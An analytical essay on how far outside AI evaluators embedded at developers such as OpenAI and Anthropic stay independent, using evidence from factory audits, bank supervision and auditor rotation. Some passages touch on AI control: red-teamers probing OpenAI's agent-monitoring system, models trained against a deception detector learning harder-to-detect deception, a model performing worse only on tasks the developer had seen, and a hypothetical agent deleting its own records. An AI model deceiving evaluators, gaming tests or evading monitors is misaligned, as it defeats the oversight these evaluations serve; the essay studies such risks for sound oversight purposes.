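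The law has some weaknesses. The Director can't veto a weapon, so the department can go ahead with one even after reading a bad report. The President can dismiss the Director, although he has to give Congress his reasons. The Director can hire an adviser who worked on the weapon by stating in writing that enough has been done to ensure impartiality, though the department's Inspector General reviews these waivers. The law also requires "sufficient professional staff" without giving a number, so staff cuts could leave the office unable to read the data it is entitled to see, even if the law stayed the same.

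### The developers' case for an agreed scope

No such statute governs contracts between AI developers and outside evaluators, and the two sides mostly negotiate the terms of each test. According to OpenAI's announcement of its embedded assessments in November 2026, quoted by thezvi, each engagement begins with "an agreed scope" and the access, resources and safety arrangements it needs.

Developers have reasonable arguments for designing tests together with assessors. The Frontier Model Forum points out that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the quality of their methods varies. Qualified assessors should therefore spend most of their time on models close to a dangerous threshold. If the developer tells them about known weaknesses, they don't have to rediscover them. A clear scope also limits how much sensitive information leaves the company. The forum wants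 assessors to receive only the information they need, because a leak of model weights or of instructions for defeating safeguards would be dangerous.

OpenAI's playbook adds a scientific argument for working closely with the developer, though it doesn't directly argue for agreeing on a scope. An evaluation report should state exactly what claim it tests, since a setup that suits one claim may not suit another. Evaluators should keep the harness and budget fixed when comparing two models, but adapt the harness to the model when measuring the most it can do. A vague brief makes it easy to confuse these aims and treat a low score in a standard setup as evidence that a model is safe.

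These arguments are strongest when the evaluator is checking something specific. The forum calls this "confirmation" and gives the example of repeating a test in which a model came just under a dangerous threshold. An agreed scope works less well for finding unexpected problems. The forum concedes that attacks on a model's safeguards can reveal vulnerabilities that "prescribed testing based on a priori agreement might miss".

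METR's *Updates* describe an exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaviour by AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator could agree with the developer on security rules, resources and a main question, but reserve some time to investigate anything that looks suspicious once the work has begun. Without that reserved time, an evaluator who notices a problem outside the agreed scope has to ask the developer for permission to pursue it.

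### Goodfire's two jobs at OpenAI

Goodfire's engagement at OpenAI goes further than co-designing a test, because Goodfire will help improve the models it assesses. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will debug models for OpenAI's researchers, monitor training runs, and publish some findings as it goes.

Goodfire has written that interpretability can be used to "instruct and shape models" as well as to examine them. Ai2, an AI research institute, describes earlier work in which Goodfire used Ai2's openly published training materials to trace a decline in a model's safety to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested changes designed to reduce the decline.

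Evaluators can be misled when they check a fix with the same tool the developer used to make it. Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers in a large test, and a deception detector catches 90 of them. The developer then trains the model until the detector finds nothing. The training may have removed only the kinds of answers the detector could catch, leaving the other ten. It may also have removed those ten, or taught the model to deceive in ways that are harder to detect. Only a different method could show which of these happened.

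OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as organisations that will independently evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. thezvi thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, although he was happy OpenAI was getting the help. Goodfire's part resembles what the Frontier Model Forum calls "supplementation", in which outsiders add expertise to a developer's own team. The forum says such work is less about evaluating claims that a model is safe. By the developers' own classification, then, people should not treat Goodfire's engagement as a check on those claims.

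Goodfire also has commercial reasons to please AI developers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, noted that the price would have been more than four times Goodfire's February 2026 valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought that staying independent and selling their technology to several developers could be worth more in the long run. OpenAI therefore did not become Goodfire's owner, but it remained a potential customer. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, which might weaken Goodfire's incentive to please OpenAI, but that investment is tiny compared with the price OpenAI considered.

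None of this makes Goodfire's technical work less useful. If OpenAI later claims that the work made a model safer, an evaluator who wasn't involved should test the claim with methods that nobody used in training.

### Fixing the method and recording the changes

A written plan can prevent many of the subtler ways of biasing a test. Before seeing any results, the evaluator records the tasks, harness, budget, scoring rules, pass mark and number of attempts. The number of attempts can matter a lot. Suppose a model can do 20% of dangerous tasks of a certain kind, and it passes the safety test if it completes fewer than 8 of 50. It has about a 19% chance of passing by luck. If the developer can run the test on three fresh sets of 50 tasks and publish the best result, the chance rises to about 47%.

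METR thinks developers would ideally publish their risk thresholds and not change them for each new model. But new tests appear all the time, and old thresholds may not fit them. As a compromise, METR suggests developers could update concrete thresholds regularly, provided they show the new ones to the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. This would have addressed METR's complaint about gpt-oss without forcing OpenAI to keep an outdated threshold.

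Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to depart from the plan. For example, they may discover halfway through that ten tasks are impossible to complete because files are missing. They should be able to drop those tasks, but they should record who asked for the change, why, and whether that person had seen the results. Readers can then see if every change the developer requested lowered the danger score, and take that into account when judging the results.

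The gpt-oss review left part of such a record. An appendix to OpenAI's published description of the model lists the outside recommendations it adopted and those it didn't. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table shows eight as implemented. METR classed its request for clear criteria as only partly addressed, which may explain the difference. If so, OpenAI counted as adopted the recommendation that METR was least satisfied with.

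A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its account for approval. METR disclosed that OpenAI, which considered the draft of the fine-tuning paper confidential, had asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published version. METR had cited these differences when discussing how OpenAI responded to its request for clear criteria. METR said that it had made no other material edit and had not changed its conclusions. Readers still can't see the differences, but they know that METR thought them relevant.

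It can help if the evaluators who designed the tasks with the developer leave the scoring to colleagues who had no part in the design. The scorers don't know which company made the model or how close it is to the pass mark. This adds little expense and works well for a hacking exercise with a clear goal. It works less well if the scorers need to ask the designers what a good answer looks like, because the designers can then pass on their own leniency.

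Someone with no stake in the release, such as a regulator or standards body, should set the pass mark. The developer could comment on a proposed mark in writing before the test, and the outside body could publish the comments with its decision. This would use the developer's knowledge of earlier models without letting the developer choose the mark.

### Held-out tasks

Evaluators can measure some of the developer's influence by keeping part of the test secret. They write all the tasks, hold back a random selection, and discuss only the rest with the developer. Because the split is random, the two groups should be about equally difficult, so a large difference in results would suggest that sharing the tasks had an effect.

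Suppose an evaluator writes 200 tasks that each require the model to do something dangerous, then shares 150 with the developer and holds back the other 50.

| | Shared | Held out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Completed by the model | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Completion rate | 8% | 20% | 11% |

If the pass mark is 10%, the model passes on the shared tasks and fails on the held-out ones. To judge whether luck could explain the gap, the evaluator compares it with the gap that random variation would typically produce if both groups had the same true rate, estimated at 11%:

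standard error = √(0.11 × 0.89 × (1/150 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.051

z = (0.20 − 0.08) / 0.051 ≈ 2.3

The gap is about 2.3 times its standard error. If sharing made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. An exact calculation, which is more reliable for small counts, gives about 3%.

If the answers to the shared tasks had leaked into the training data, the model would probably have done better on those tasks than on the others. It did worse, so a likelier explanation is that it learned to refuse or fail the tasks the developer had seen, without losing the underlying ability. In that case, the shared tasks make the model look safer than it is.

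The result doesn't prove that the developer cheated. Its engineers may have used the shared tasks in good faith to improve the model's safeguards, without realising that the improvement would fail on unfamiliar tasks. The result could also be due to chance, particularly if the evaluator makes many such comparisons. Among 20 comparisons with no real difference, on average one will show a gap that would occur by chance only 5% of the time.

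The evaluator may have caused the gap, for example by running the held-out tasks later with a better harness. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If six of the ten completed held-out tasks are versions of the same puzzle, the ten provide much less evidence than ten independent tasks would.

Even if the gap is real, it could be much smaller or larger than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 24 percentage points. The held-out result alone is compatible with a true completion rate between about 11% and 33%. The evaluator could learn more by reading the model's answers to separate refusals from failed attempts, searching the training records for the shared tasks, and writing new tasks to be graded by scorers who don't know which tasks the developer has seen.

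Similar results on both groups wouldn't be conclusive either. If the model had completed seven of the held-out tasks, or 14%, z would have been only about 1.3, and luck could easily explain the gap. With only 50 held-out tasks, the comparison can detect only a large effect. It also can't reveal problems that affect both groups equally, such as a weak harness or a question that is too narrow.

Held-out tasks are hard to keep secret from the developer. An evaluator who runs them on the developer's servers sends the developer every question, so the two need an agreement that the developer won't store or read the questions. Embedded evaluators who use company equipment have the same problem. Once the evaluator shows the developer which held-out tasks the model completed, so that the developer can fix the weakness, those tasks are no longer secret and the evaluator has to keep writing new ones.

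Evaluators could get more tasks from developers. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that AI companies give their internal tests to outside organisations, which would run them on a wider range of models and publish the results but not the tasks. Rival developers would then face questions they hadn't seen. The company that wrote a test would still know every question, so its model's score should count for less.

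## What years of close contact do to judgement

Evaluators' judgement may change as they spend months among a developer's staff, even if a written plan and secret tasks can protect the test from the developer's influence. This is the familiarity threat, and it can arise without payment, pressure or dishonesty.

### How familiarity changes judgement

An evaluator often has good reasons to start trusting people instead of checking them. Suppose she asks an engineer for the records behind 20 of his statements, and all 20 turn out to be true. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every level of reliability as equally likely, puts the chance that his next statement is false at 1 in 22, or about 5%. If she is short of time, she should probably check somebody else. But the rule assumes that the next statement resembles the earlier ones, and those may have been about routine matters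 such as server capacity, while the next one is about an accident that was his fault.

Evaluators can also adopt the firm's way of describing its problems. For example, an evaluator might ask in her first week why nobody looks at an AI agent's alarms on Saturdays, and be told that weekend alarms are "noise". Six months later, she might use the word herself and no longer wonder how her hosts know. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, suggested that auditors who return to the same factory concentrate on the kinds of problem they found last time and come to share the managers' perspective, whereas a new team looks at different things.

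Friendships and job prospects make a critical report harder to write. An evaluator who writes that the safety team ignored a warning may embarrass someone she has had lunch with all winter. She may also hope to work for the firm one day. That hope won't necessarily make her lenient, since a sensible firm might prefer to hire the person who found the fault, but she can't be sure this firm would.

An evaluator who has grown too close to a firm may be as unaware of her bias as the forensic experts were of theirs, so asking her to promise that she will report everything she finds doesn't help much. This differs from taking a bribe or softening a report to keep a contract, where the evaluator has noticed the fault and decided to hide it. However, Short and colleagues note that managers who know an auditor well may feel bold enough to offer a bribe.

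### Factory auditors who came back

Short and colleagues had unusually good data on repeated contact. Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers use child labour, underpay workers or block fire exits. One of the world's largest companies doing these audits gave the researchers records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. Each factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare different teams' audits of the same factory.

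Teams recorded 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before. The average was 6.5 violations per audit, and the estimate for teams with a returning member was 6.2.

Other features of the audits mattered at least as much. In the table, the figure for length of service is calculated from the coefficients that Short and colleagues published, and the other figures are their estimates.

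| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent pays, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| The best-trained member has taken one more course | 2% more |
| The longest-serving member has five years' service, not one | about 20% more |

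Having a returning auditor is associated with a difference about half as large as the one associated with payment by the factory, and about as large as the effect of two training courses. Short and colleagues found no clear effect of graduate degrees, so training in specific skills, such as spotting a falsified payroll, seems to matter more than general education.

The researchers avoided a problem that affects most studies of auditors, because the factories didn't choose their auditors. The auditing company told the researchers that it assigned staff based on language skills, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor. A factory with something to hide therefore had little chance to request a friendly auditor from the previous year.

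Short and colleagues also had to allow for real improvement. Factories fix some problems between audits, and a returning auditor can only appear at a second or later audit. The average factory's fourth audit recorded 2.8 fewer violations than its first, about nine times the drop of 0.3 associated with a returning auditor. They adjusted for the number of earlier audits, but a small error in such a large adjustment could create or hide an effect of 0.3. Some of the drop could also be due to managers learning what to hide.

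In Gujarat, engineering colleges independently checked the auditors' work. Nobody did that for the audits Short and colleagues studied, so the number of violations recorded is an imperfect measure of audit quality. A returning auditor might not record a blocked exit because she has stopped looking, or because she knows from her last visit that what looks like an exit is really a cupboard. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't identify the mechanisms behind their results.

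The factory data are better evidence that familiarity can matter than of how much it would matter in an AI company. A factory auditor who returns has usually spent very little time on the site, while an embedded evaluator may be there every working day. The effect could be much larger after 200 days, but the evaluator would also have had that time to learn how the firm works, and the factory data provide little evidence of how useful that knowledge is.

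### Why new auditors also fail

Research on financial auditors suggests that learning about a client over time helps their judgement more than familiarity harms it. Researchers have often found more audit failures in the first few years of an auditor's relationship with a client than in later years. If familiarity were the main danger, failures would become more common as the relationship got longer.

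Auditors who are new to a client have obvious disadvantages. They don't know which warehouse tends to miscount its stock, or that the sales director books orders early every December. They also depend more on the client's staff to explain things, and can't yet tell when an explanation is odd. An evaluator newly embedded at an AI company has the same handicap, and won't know which dashboards the engineers have stopped trusting.

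However, companies and auditors choose each other, and this can produce the same pattern even if auditors learn nothing. Suppose an accounting firm takes on 1,000 clients. 200 are shaky, each with a 5% chance of an audit failure per year, and 800 are sound, each with a 0.5% chance. The firm should expect 14 failures in the first year, a rate of 1.4%. Over the next five years it parts with 150 of the shaky clients and keeps everyone else. It should then expect 6.5 failures a year among 850 clients, a rate of about 0.8%, even though its auditors are no better than before.

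Because companies choose whether to keep their auditors, studies can also miss harm from familiarity. A company with a lenient auditor has reason to keep it, and if the leniency never comes to light, researchers count those years as successes. They can reduce these problems by comparing clients of similar size and financial health, but they can't easily measure how honest a client's managers are.

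The two kinds of research also measure different relationships. Short and colleagues followed individual auditors who returned to a factory, whereas studies of financial audit often count how many years a company has kept the same accounting firm. An accounting firm can stay for 20 years while its staff change several times. Both results could be right if organisations benefit from long experience of a client and individuals become too comfortable with it.

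### Resident examiners at the New York Fed

Bank supervision is a closer comparison for embedded AI evaluation, as Anthropic has pointed out. Large American banks have long had resident examiners, government supervisors who work at the bank instead of visiting for occasional inspections. People worry that these examiners will fall into regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to oversee.

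The best-known account of the problem comes from a study requested by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), which supervises some of the country's largest banks. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, had previously advised the New York Fed on how it examined banks. He told the Senate that its president, Bill Dudley, invited him in late spring 2009, after the financial crisis, to do a project on systemic risk, the danger that trouble spreads through the whole financial system (Beim, 2014).

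According to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed Secret Recordings and Culture Clash* (2014), Beim wrote in a harsh 27-page report that a number of people thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had therefore been less aggressive in finding and following up on problems. One supervisor described his own experience as regulatory capture.

But much of what Beim described had more to do with how the New York Fed treated its own staff. Examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting their superiors. Managers insisted on consensus and put findings through layers of vetting that weakened them. Gatekeepers used secrecy and their own authority to protect the banks. Moving examiners' desks out of the banks would not stop them fearing their bosses. Beim also relied on what people said after an embarrassing crisis, and he didn't compare resident examiners with visiting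 ones.

The public got a more direct view in 2014, when journalists published excerpts from Carmen Segarra's secret recordings of meetings. The New York Fed had hired Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011 to examine the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and dismissed her the following year. She said she lost her job for refusing to soften a finding about how Goldman handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed rejected her allegations.

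Her account fits the idea that newcomers notice things that established colleagues have learned to accept. But she may also have overestimated a problem that her more experienced colleagues understood better. The recordings can show what people said, but not who was right about Goldman's policies. They also cover only one examiner's meetings, and she was in a dispute with her employer.

Segarra wasn't the only one to complain. In *Senate Hearing 113-570*, a U.S. senator refers to troubling reports from former employees about the teams examining Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. The complaints included internal struggles among examiners and a failure to value expertise, which again suggests that the New York Fed's management was at least part of the problem.

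### When supervisors moved further away

Two groups of researchers have studied cases in which American supervisors moved away from the banks they oversaw. Both found that the banks behaved worse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if closeness did more harm than good.

In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied what happened after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices. The banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time. All three make a bank more likely to fail because they leave it with less of a cushion when loans go bad.

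The changes were greater where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisor. In *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017), Gopalan and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss of "soft" information, which is hard to collect from a distance. A supervisor who visits often may notice, for example, that the head of lending has become evasive about one large borrower. The researchers conclude that the benefits of local supervision outweigh any conflicts of interest it creates.

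Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage found, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, that banks whose supervisory office had closed suffered larger loan losses and failed more often during the financial crisis of 2008–09. These results make it less likely that distant supervisors had allowed more lending simply because they were less fussy about harmless risks. Nearby supervisors had made banks set money aside for bad loans sooner and had restricted large cash payouts. They had also given advice that improved the banks' returns for the risks they took, and an examiner who gives such advice can end up judging her own suggestions.

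These findings are better evidence of how distance affects banks than Beim's interviews or Segarra's recordings, because the researchers compared the affected banks with similar ones. But the regulator didn't close offices at random. If it closed offices where it expected little trouble, and trouble then came, the closures would look more harmful than they were.

The bigger difficulty is that the studies compare a near office with a distant one. A supervisor with an office in the next town can visit often and still go back each evening to colleagues who don't work for the bank, which is harder for a resident examiner. Supervision could improve as examiners move from 200 miles away to 20 and then get worse as they move into the building, and neither study would detect the decline.

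*OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reported on 28 September that Jonathan Gould, the US Comptroller of the Currency, was limiting the number of days that examiners can spend at the national banks they oversee. AI evaluators, by contrast, are now moving into closer contact with the firms they assess. Anthropic had announced its agreement with Accenture ten days before the report on Gould.

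Gould made his decision as part of a wider effort to narrow supervision, so it is a weak argument against embedded evaluation. He could reduce familiarity without narrowing supervision by having examiners do as much work as before from their own offices. If they do less, the field-office studies suggest that some banks will take more risk. AI evaluators could test a similar compromise by working from their own offices and visiting for interviews, provided the developer lets them read its records off-site.

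### Changing the people or the firm

Rotation rules limit how long an auditor can work with the same client. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit has to hand over to another partner after five years, but the accounting firm can stay. The European Union generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years. Member states can allow longer if the company puts the audit out to tender or hires two firms to do it jointly.

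Bank regulators mostly rotate individuals. GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency moved the lead examiners of large banks to a different bank every five years. According to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rotated the examiners in charge at large banks and let those at small banks lead no more than two examinations in a row. But it didn't require its case managers to rotate, so they could oversee the same large bank for years.

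A five-year limit may be too long to prevent familiarity. In the factory data, an auditor counted as returning after a single earlier visit. If returning auditors did become more lenient, an evaluator who shares an office with the firm could do so well before her fifth year.

Evaluators on shorter postings have less time to use what they learn. Suppose a newcomer needs six months to understand an AI laboratory well enough to do useful work. That is half of a one-year posting but only a tenth of a five-year one. Apollo's team at OpenAI has only four months, which gives it less time to grow close to its hosts but also little time to learn how the company works.

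Short and colleagues recommend rotating auditors, but their own estimates imply that rotation can easily backfire. Sending a new auditor is associated with about 4% more recorded violations. If the longest-serving member of her team has three years' experience instead of four, the number recorded falls by roughly the same amount, cancelling the gain from rotation. Several auditing managers also told the researchers that sending the same people back could make an audit faster and cheaper, because they already knew the site.

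Organisations can keep some of the knowledge by replacing people gradually. METR could swap two of its six staff at Anthropic every year. Nobody would stay longer than three years, and at least four people would always know how the company works. But those four would also teach new staff which employees to trust and which alarms to ignore, so the newcomers might adopt the team's assumptions in their first month.

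Replacing the whole accounting firm gives a company a more thorough fresh look than replacing only the partner. A new firm has no earlier opinions to defend, whereas a new partner at the same firm may be reluctant to contradict a colleague. The outgoing firm also has a reason to be careful in its final year, because it knows another firm will soon read that year's accounts closely. Short and colleagues mention that California's greenhouse gas rules similarly require companies to change the firm that verifies their emissions every six years.

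Changing evaluators means the client must pay for a new organisation to learn everything from the beginning, and failures seem to be most common in those early years. The change also does little if there are few organisations to choose from. Developers of the most capable AI models might end up rotating among the same few evaluators, and each evaluator would know that a developer it leaves this year may consider hiring it again in ten years.

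### Going to work for the firm

Evaluators who are rotated can still hope for a job at a firm they have assessed. A cooling-off period removes that hope for a while by making them wait before they can work there. In the United States, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top finance officers worked on its audit for that accounting firm within roughly the previous year. Senior bank examiners also have to wait a year before working for a bank if they held that role there for at least two of their last 12 months in government.

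A one-year wait is not very long for somebody who can expect another 20 years of higher pay. A longer wait would weaken the temptation more, but an evaluator who could earn $200,000 a year more at the developer would lose that amount for every year she had to wait. Unless her employer can afford to compensate her, fewer talented people will apply. Companies and regulators would also lose some useful exchange of knowledge, since former examiners can explain to a bank what supervisors worry about.

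A ban that stops an evaluator from joining only the firm she assessed restricts her less than a broader ban, because she can still go to a competitor. It works best when there are several competitors. In AI, a specialist under such a ban may have only a few comparable employers left, and some of them may be her next clients.

Regulators can also review the work of examiners who leave. The FDIC reviews some departing examiners' papers, and GAO found that the agency could better identify when to start a review by changing its departure procedures. A reviewer could check whether an examiner who has just joined a bank was unusually lenient towards it in her last year at the regulator. This wouldn't stop anybody from taking a job, but it might deter examiners from writing favourable reports to get one.

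It would help to know how often staff move between evaluators and the firms they assess. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* includes figures on Federal Reserve examiners of the largest banks who had come from the financial industry and went back to it between 2011 and July 2016. AI evaluators could publish similar figures for each developer. If two of an evaluator's 60 staff had joined a developer in five years, outsiders would have little to worry about. They would have more reason to worry if 20 had joined and most of them had worked on that developer's models.

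### Asking colleagues who don't work there

Evaluators can also send their findings to a colleague who has no relationship with the firm's staff. At the time of GAO's review, different staff at the OCC reviewed examination findings before the agency issued final conclusions to a bank. A reviewer may ask why the draft describes a serious failure as a "process gap", or why the team accepted an explanation without seeing any records.

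Reviewers need a record of how examiners reached their conclusions. GAO found that the OCC didn't require examiners or managers to record key discussions with bankers, although these could influence whether the OCC took action. The OCC also had a policy of deleting certain drafts. If a banker talks an examiner out of a finding and nobody records the conversation, a reviewer in another city will see only a report without that finding.

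Review by a colleague away from the site also carries a risk. She may be less fond of the firm, but she also knows less about it and may be more worried about an argument with its chief executive. The New York Fed illustrates this risk, because the layers of vetting that Beim criticised there were a kind of review. In the defence audit of the satellite launches, a regional manager had the auditors' draft opinion raised.

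The reviewers should therefore find it easier to strengthen a report than to weaken it. An evaluation organisation could let them ask questions and demand evidence, but require a written explanation whenever they remove or soften a finding. It could also keep the original draft. These steps would slow down reports, especially when the reviewer needs an explanation of how the developer's systems work, but they would let a later investigator tell whether a finding disappeared on site or at headquarters.

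### A small social circle

Rotation and outside review help less if the replacement and the reviewer are in the same social circle as the firm's staff. Critics of AI evaluation, including some who share the evaluators' fears about the technology, point out that evaluators and developers often have the same former employers, funders and acquaintances. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as did Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute.

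The critics argue that evaluators with the same background as developers will worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones. Evaluators may also want their conclusions to seem reasonable to friends at the companies, and may avoid criticism that could hurt their careers. The argument doesn't depend on any of them being dishonest. This is the familiarity threat across a whole profession, and it can exist before an evaluator starts work at a company.

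Defenders reply, much as the safety consultant Robin Bloomfield did, that people with the necessary expertise tend to know each other already. They add that financial regulators also hire from banks, because someone who has never worked with complicated trades may not recognise a suspicious one.

The defenders also object to inferring bias from personal connections. Friends and former housemates can disagree in public, and a connection from many years ago may mean very little now. They would prefer critics to point to something an evaluator did, such as dropping a justified finding. The critics answer that outsiders rarely see such things and have to rely on the evidence they have, and that even weak evidence can add up when there are many connections.

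A shared former employer is poor evidence that a particular report is biased, but it is a fair reason to ask for a safeguard. It would be unreasonable, though, to treat a party that two people attended in 2017 like a marriage or a recent job.

The direction of any bias is also less clear than critics suggest. A circle of people who worry about catastrophic risks, like donors who fear AI, may push assessments towards alarm as well as leniency. In either case, they may pay too little attention to more ordinary harms. Friendship with a developer's staff is therefore only part of the problem, and the rest would remain even if every evaluator were a stranger to the staff but had the same training.

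Shared habits of thought matter most when the public relies on several evaluators to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose two evaluators each miss 30% of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same fault only 9% of the time. If they always overlook the same things, the figure stays at 30%, and the second evaluator reassures the public without catching anything new. The real overlap is probably somewhere in between. For instance, two of Apollo's co-founders later joined Goodfire, and both organisations are now working at OpenAI, but their methods differ considerably.

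An evaluation team could reduce the overlap by including one or two people from outside AI, such as a former bank examiner or an engineer who has investigated rail accidents. They would need help with the technical work and would ask many questions whose answers seemed obvious to everyone else. Some would waste time, but one might be about the weekend alarms.

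## Who controls access and publication

Even an evaluator who asks the right questions needs the firm to show her the relevant records and let her publish what she finds. METR had little control over access or publication in its early work. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, before OpenAI and Anthropic released them. Some people concluded that METR had become the companies' auditor. METR replied that it had not audited either company's model, and described the work as research collaboration or an informal trial of what an audit might involve.

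METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, which left it with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected its findings to affect the decision to release a model. At OpenAI, METR also couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 or test the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems.

METR's access has since improved more than its freedom to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a second version labelled "railfree" and raw reasoning traces. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results, a requirement METR disclosed at the top of the post.

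### How a firm can shape a report without changing its conclusions

A firm can influence what readers learn without changing the evaluator's conclusions. It can make the evaluator less likely to find a fault by narrowing the scope of the evaluation, choosing which staff the evaluator meets or granting access late. It can also make a fault harder to report convincingly by removing evidence from the report or declining to invite the evaluator back.

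A review with a narrow scope can mislead readers. For example, they might have taken the outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests as approval of the release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. An evaluator with that job can test a claim rigorously but has no reason to examine a system the company has made no claims about.

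The choice of which staff to interview can matter as much. Suppose 50 engineers worked on a project, and five of them know that their manager ignored a warning. If the evaluator interviews ten of the 50 at random, she has about a 69% chance of reaching at least one of the five. If she has to choose her ten from a company-approved list of 20 that includes only one of the five, the chance falls to 50%. If the list includes none of them, she has no chance. This can happen without anyone lying to her, and the company may have had an innocent reason for the list, such as sparing people with urgent deadlines.

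Delay can also be unintentional. Security staff may need two weeks to set up an outsider's accounts, which is a third of a six-week assessment. Whatever the cause, the evaluator then has to drop some of her questions or ask the company for an extension.

A redaction can weaken a conclusion without removing it. Suppose an evaluator writes that a monitor missed serious misbehaviour in 60 of 200 tests, and describes a case in which an agent deleted its own records. The company removes both details. The evaluator can still write that the monitor missed some serious misbehaviour, but readers can't tell whether it missed one case or 60, and a company spokesman can reply that no monitor is perfect. METR removed several details that supported the key claims in its Frontier Risk Report, and it did not mark each removal.

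Evaluators who take no money may still hope to be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for their privileged access. A company can create this pressure without threatening anyone, simply by describing the first assessment as a pilot, which suggests that more work may follow.

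### The promises of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their laboratories. He wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reports. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that his company would also expand outsiders' access. He promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI added that they should have "editorial independence".

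Both promises left many details unspecified. Access varies among employees, and a head of security can open very different files from a receptionist. OpenAI also said that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that companies could protect sensitive information. OpenAI could therefore fully respect the assessors' editorial independence and still agree only to narrow questions.

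The evaluators' open letter followed on 18 September, and by October more than 200 researchers had signed it. The signatories set out five conditions, which the AI Evaluator Forum published:

- Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control.
- Companies admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
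- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without a filter, and companies can redact only for a limited time and to protect specific interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, for example by suing.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. The only exceptions protect sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

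Unlike Altman's promise, the last condition specifies which employee an evaluator should resemble. The signatories would also let a company keep trade secrets out of a published report for a while, but not use them as a reason to deny the evaluator access. The evaluator could then take the secrets into account even while the report omits them.

Governments did little to settle the terms. In late September, Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page White House accord that included independent evaluation but did not specify how to carry it out, so the companies and evaluators had to negotiate. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October. METR published its own proposals on 14 October, asking for private interviews with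 staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms with METR the next day. Reuters reports that METR's six staff can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams do, but can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can criticise publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

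UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, lists the same three kinds of information as things Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. Redacting information is different from withholding it from METR, because METR can still base a conclusion on architecture it can't publish, but may not be able to reach one if it can't see the architecture at all. Architecture affects, for example, whether a model has to reason in text that people can read, which is one of the main things a safety evaluator would want to know. On Reuters' account, the terms fall short of the open letter, whose signatories made no exception for architecture.

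The right to criticise redactions gives METR some bargaining power. METR could write that readers would underestimate a risk because Anthropic had removed a figure, and Anthropic might prefer to publish the figure. But Anthropic makes the final decision, and readers who can't see the figure have to guess which side is being reasonable.

METR is the only evaluator working on these terms. Anthropic is building a three-tier system, with METR in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier.

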